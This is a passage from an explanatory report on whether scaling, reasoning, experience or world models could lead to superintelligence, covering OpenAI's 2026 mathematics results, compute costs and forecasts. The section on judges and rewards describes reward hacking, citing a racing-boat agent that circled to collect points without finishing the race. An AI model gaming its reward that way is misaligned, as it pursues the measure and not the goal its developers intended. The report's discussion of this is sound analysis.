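| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Five physicists have the 1,147-page proof, but the public doesn't |

Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that, in the Navier–Stokes case, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that their contents differed. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody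 had yet checked whether the formal statements in the new batch were the intended ones.

Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Corrections are normal in research, but one mistake can invalidate several manuscripts when they rely on one another. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

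It is also unclear how much the models' results depend on human work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That sounds like the combining of knowledge that Abreu and colleagues describe, although no mathematician had made the two methods compatible before.

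If most of the claims hold, a machine has done mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to do for decades. That would be strong evidence that systems trained to imitate people can surpass them if they can also deliberate and practise. It wouldn't be superintelligence, because the achievement is in one field. OpenAI hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from reading, from practice with checked answers or from hours of thinking.

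### When nobody can check the answer

Mathematics may be a misleading guide to other fields. Many important questions, such as whether a policy will work or a theory is worth pursuing, have no automatic checker like Lean. Developers can ask people or other models to judge the answers, but even a good judge becomes unreliable when correct answers are rare.

Imagine a judge that always accepts correct answers but sometimes accepts wrong ones too. The table shows what share of the rewarded answers would be correct:

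| Wrong answers the judge accepts | If half of all attempts are correct | If 1% of attempts are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 17% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |

A judge that accepts one wrong answer in 20 is good enough for training on routine problems. On problems at the limit of a model's ability, the same judge would give five out of six rewards to wrong answers, so training would teach the model to produce more of them. Lean's near-perfect record therefore matters most on these problems.

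Relying on human judges is another limit, because Silver and Sutton argue that a system rewarded for answers experts approve of can't learn a strategy that experts underrate. They would rather reward the results of a system's actions. For example, someone who tastes a cake gives better feedback than someone who only reads the recipe. Rewarding measured results can also go wrong if the measure doesn't match the intended goal. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which programs learned to steer racing boats in circles, collecting points without finishing the race.

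Skill might still carry over from checkable fields to others. A model that has learned to detect its own errors in proofs could plausibly do the same in a legal argument. According to Transformer, though, models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clearly right move. The October manuscripts offer a small piece of evidence from mathematics, where clarity isn't checkable even though correctness is. A senior mathematician quoted by Information Age found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

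### Correction from the physical world

A system can also check its beliefs against the physical world, which is a better argument for sensory data than the amount of video available. For example, a bridge can collapse even if its designer was sure it would stand. Silver and Sutton argue that people abandoned animism, and later Newtonian mechanics, by making predictions and testing them against reality. They think that without such tests, even a very sophisticated system would only repeat existing human beliefs. They propose agents that learn from their own actions over months or years, with rewards such as a patient's resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material.

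Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised over $1 billion. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

This is an argument for experience, which differs from recorded sensory data because an agent can choose what to find out next, while a recording stays the same however much the model improves. Suppose a system has to find how far a box can extend over a table's edge before it falls, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it can place the box itself, it can halve the remaining range with each trial and finish in 10 trials. If it watches boxes that other people have placed at random, it will need around 2,000 examples. It would need even more from real footage, because people rarely leave boxes close to the tipping point.

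Experience doesn't have to be sensory. Silver and Sutton's proposal includes digital actions such as running code. But new facts about proteins or galaxies have to come from observation at some point.

### Could a language model have discovered relativity?

Zahavy, who worked on AlphaProof, argues for physical intuition by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He accepts that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions but couldn't have come up with those assumptions.

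Einstein had almost no reason to look for a new theory of gravity if the goal was better prediction. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration. The only known failure of Newton's theory was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. The unexplained drift is about 43 arcseconds a century, and Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds in that time. A model trained to predict Mercury's position would therefore have gained very little accuracy from a new theory.

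Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Dropped objects would fall to the floor just as they do on Earth, so he concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks this step relied on the remembered feeling of weight, which language models lack. He doesn't think passive video would supply it, because a video generator can show an apple falling only because such clips usually continue that way. The simulated worlds he proposes would let a system intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable. Google's Genie 3 generates worlds of this kind, but Transformer reports that agents can stay in them for only a few minutes and can't do much there.

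Zahavy restricts his proposal to the physical sciences, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it. Other researchers dispute it within the physical sciences. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) says that Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete amounts arose from a contradiction in theory, without physical interaction. But Planck was also trying to explain precise measurements of heat radiation, so his case suggests less that theorists can do without observation than that they can do without bodily experience. *Abduction Without a Body* (2026) similarly argues that not every scientific leap needs continuous contact with the world. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the limit Zahavy proposes as debated, because systems such as Co-Scientist have proposed hypotheses with predictions that laboratories later confirmed.

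*LLMs can’t jump* relies on one historical case, Einstein's work on relativity, which current models can't repeat because their training data already covers it. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether a model can abandon its usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out. Several models did so, but the test supplied the conditions, while Einstein had to think of them himself. Training a large model only on text from before 1907 would be a fairer experiment, though there may not be enough such text.

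Even if Zahavy is right, his example doesn't support sensory training without deliberation. Einstein worked through what would happen in the imaginary box without making any new observation. That is deliberation, done with a mental model of the world instead of written steps.

### The cost of learning by experiment

Learning from the physical world is slow compared with learning from a proof checker. If 1,000 robots each ran one-minute trials around the clock, they would need 69 days to complete as many trials as AlphaProof generated proofs. If 1,000 laboratories each ran week-long experiments, they would need about 1,900 years. Better learning methods could reduce the number of trials, but current ones need many. Waymo's driverless cars have travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while a writer for Transformer passed her driving test after about 50 hours of practice.

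Simulators make it easy to run many trials. AlphaZero's success depended on a perfect simulator, which was possible because the rules of chess completely define the game. A simulator of the physical world contains only the physics that its designers put in or that a network learned from recordings. A system that practised entirely in a simulator built on Newton's laws would never encounter the part of the drift in Mercury's orbit that those laws don't explain.

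## How far can each kind of scaling go, and what do researchers expect?

Practising in software is much faster than running physical experiments, but it still takes chips, electricity and money. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but has to pay for deliberation again with each question.

### Larger training runs

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that pretraining for OpenAI's o3-generation models took about 10²⁵ operations. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, he says that GPT-4.5 used about ten times more.

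The trillion-parameter model in this report's earlier example needed 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations to train on its visual data, about 150 times as many as GPT-4.5 needed. If training compute kept growing at the old rate, developers would reach that amount in 2028.

Electricity limits would make such a run slow but not impossible. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If its chips perform 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, roughly what Nvidia's 2022 chips achieve when the energy for cooling is included, the run would take about 20 months at full power. Newer chips would shorten it.

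Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before. That money covers running models for customers and ordinary cloud computing as well as training, so we can't work out the size of training runs from it.

Developers disclose little about the leading models of 2026, so it isn't clear whether they came from larger pretraining runs. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the long growth in training computation had already ended. Genewein and colleagues found that later training stages have begun to overtake pretraining, which is consistent with Ord's argument but could also have happened if pretraining kept growing and reinforcement learning grew faster.

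### Why longer reasoning costs more

A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it writes. It also compares that token with all the earlier ones, so tokens late in a chain cost more than early ones. For a standard dense transformer whose internal vectors have d entries, writing k chains of T tokens each takes roughly

2 × N × k × T × (1 + T/(12d)) operations

The compute required is proportional to the number of chains but grows faster than their length. With d = 8,192, the comparisons add 15% to the compute for a 15,000-token chain and double it for a 100,000-token one. Lengthening a chain from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens triples the total compute. Some newer designs limit how far back the comparisons go, which reduces their number but not the 2N operations per token.

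Long chains also take up memory, because the chips have to store a record of each earlier token until the chain ends, and parallel chains need separate records. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage of compute is likely soon, particularly for agents that work through long tasks, and that it would raise the price of the best models.

Total capacity is still large. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

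### Ord's case that reasoning scales expensively

Ord's argument starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show that the model's score on AIME problems rose from roughly 20% to 80% when it used about 100 times more computation to think at answer time. Using about 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%.

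Ord concludes that raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much of it. Extrapolating from the values he read off the graph gives about 4,300 times if the score rises in a straight line on the graph and about 11,000 times if it follows a logistic curve, so his figure is reasonable but rough. He found a similar pattern in OpenAI's graph for o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

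At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training computation because they were using so little of it. If it grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining computation, the total rises by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025.

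He also estimates that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to come from about 100 times more pretraining. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 processors with five data centres the size of the one that trained it, and using five years of the world's electricity.

Ord expects further gains to come mainly from longer reasoning, which he describes as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. That distinction matters less under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which is based on performance. But longer thinking is a poor substitute for intelligence when the model has no promising idea to work on.

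In the discussion thread, Ord wrote in February 2026 that gains from exponentially growing inputs can't continue forever. He expected noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards, so it is too early to judge his forecast. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% in May 2026 to 100% in November, but Ord had warned that benchmarks that ignore cost might not show a slowdown.

### Epoch AI's reply on falling prices

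Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes how long the resulting costs will last. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly because developers train smaller models to match larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and use better chips.

Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given result generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500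 two years later.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from a few points read off graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis. In another study of reinforcement learning, a better algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement, though the study used much less computation than o1 or o3. Developers may therefore have made reinforcement learning considerably more efficient since those models.

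Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested the claim about prices with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token then available. This is better than comparing prices per token alone, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes many of them.

Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points, which are also consistent with no fall.

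Some of the decline comes from competition and cheaper chips. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual improvement to better models and software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this figure is much lower than other measures of efficiency progress and gives it half the weight in a combined estimate.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3 to 18 times a year. The table shows what would happen to a $10 task if both trends continued:

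| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's best performance | $10 | $1–$2 | $0.10–$0.40 |
| Using the best model available by then | $10 | $30–$180 | $90–$3,240 |

So Ord can be right about the newest abilities while Epoch AI is right about older ones. Falling prices would affect how soon people could afford to use superintelligence widely, but they wouldn't help if no amount of extra reasoning could produce it.

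Gundlach and colleagues also found that about half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending. But when they counted only the seven models that set new records, controlling for price did not change the trend. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from that of time.

A model can also cost more to run because it is doing a larger task, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* emphasises. Another Redwood Research post considers tasks of the length, measured in human working time, that models complete half the time. Each attempt costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. Since half the attempts fail, each success costs closer to 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempts worked.

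### Is text the problem?

LeCun and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li both think that language models learn from the wrong kind of data. At a 2026 conference in Paris, LeCun said there were still no household robots, no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that could match a house cat, The Next Web reports. He concludes that text leaves out most of how the physical world works, even when it is combined with images turned into tokens.

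In *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025), Li called language models "wordsmiths in the dark". UVA School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence* quotes her claim that the best models that accept both text and images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. She also wrote that they couldn't navigate mazes or predict basic physics.

Some of this is already out of date, since Gemini 4 Argon later solved 87% of the Flip Test's realistic pairs. It learned from language as well as images, so its success supports Li's view that models need to see, but not the idea that language is a dead end.

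### Is passive training the problem?

David Silver doubts that imitating recordings of any kind, whether video or text, will lead to superintelligence. He is betting on agents that learn from experience and play, and his main evidence is AlphaZero. When he raised money for his company in April 2026, he said other kinds of AI would succeed without him, according to the publication Transformer.

LeCun partly agrees, since his design includes a system that acts and learns from the results. Li doesn't propose a system that only watches either. She thinks robots need to keep learning after their initial training, according to TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models*. She expects meaningful advances within about five years.

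### Is more scale enough?

Sutskever doubts scaling itself. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that the scale is so large, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people, and more video wouldn't obviously fix that.

Hassabis is less certain. In the 2026 podcast interview that Transformer quotes, he gave even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, which left a substantial chance that existing techniques, with some innovation, would reach AGI. He was talking about AGI, not superintelligence. Google DeepMind is preparing for either outcome, since it develops both language models and world models.

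Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more confident in the current approach. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made scaling laws for language models widely known. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He wants companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development, which suggests he doesn't expect progress to stall soon.

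If Amodei is right, today's methods might not have to reach superintelligence themselves, because they could help researchers find whatever is missing. But the systems giving that help are language models that learn from practice and reason step by step, so their success wouldn't be evidence that sensory data alone is enough.

### What companies are betting on

Several researchers who want a different approach have raised large sums to pursue it:

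| Company | Main approach | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models that predict summaries | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Learning from experience | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Li) | Models of three-dimensional space | $1.23 billion by February 2026 |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million in its latest round |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models joined to symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

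The World Labs figure comes from The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*, and the others from Transformer. These sums show how strongly founders and investors believe in the ideas, but not whether the ideas are correct. AMI Labs raised its money with no plans to generate revenue. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's world models to GPT-2, the 2019 language model. Transformer adds that world models will need far more data to improve as much as language models did with GPT-3.

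World Labs has since been sold to the chipmaker AMD. World Labs (2026) announced the all-share deal on 28 September, when it was worth about $8.2 billion. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that the sale closed and that Li became AMD's chief scientist. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) gives the closing date as 13 November, when the shares were worth about $8.0 billion.

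The price is weak evidence that world models will lead to superintelligence. AMD was already an investor in World Labs and said that understanding how advanced models use computers would help it plan its products. It also competes with Nvidia, which already offers open world models and had invested in World Labs too. Both chipmakers could profit from world models useful for robots and games, even if those models never come close to human intelligence.

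According to Transformer, World Labs wrote that the video worlds generated by Google's Genie 3 and by one of its own models show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city can look flawless from above but break down when someone tries to drive through it.

### Surveys and forecasts

In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is the most direct survey evidence against the view that scaling is enough. But reasoning models were still new at the time, and respondents could have taken "current approaches" to mean only larger pretraining runs or all the methods in use combined. They could also have given the same answer whether they thought AGI needed one modest new idea or that the entire field was on the wrong track.

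The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive, rather than which methods would produce it. In results published in June 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) in 2047. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

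The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, or growing about six- to eightfold a year. The measured systems combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and deliberation, so the trend can't show how much each contributes.

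None of these surveys and forecasts addresses whether scaling sensory data alone would be enough. A respondent who doubts current approaches might think more video, more reasoning or something else is needed, and a forecast date doesn't show which method the forecaster has in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. That is a reason to doubt confident predictions that today's methods will soon stall, but it doesn't necessarily mean AGI will arrive before 2050. As Ord points out, developers apply reinforcement learning mainly where answers are easy to check, so benchmark scores may now exaggerate progress on other tasks.
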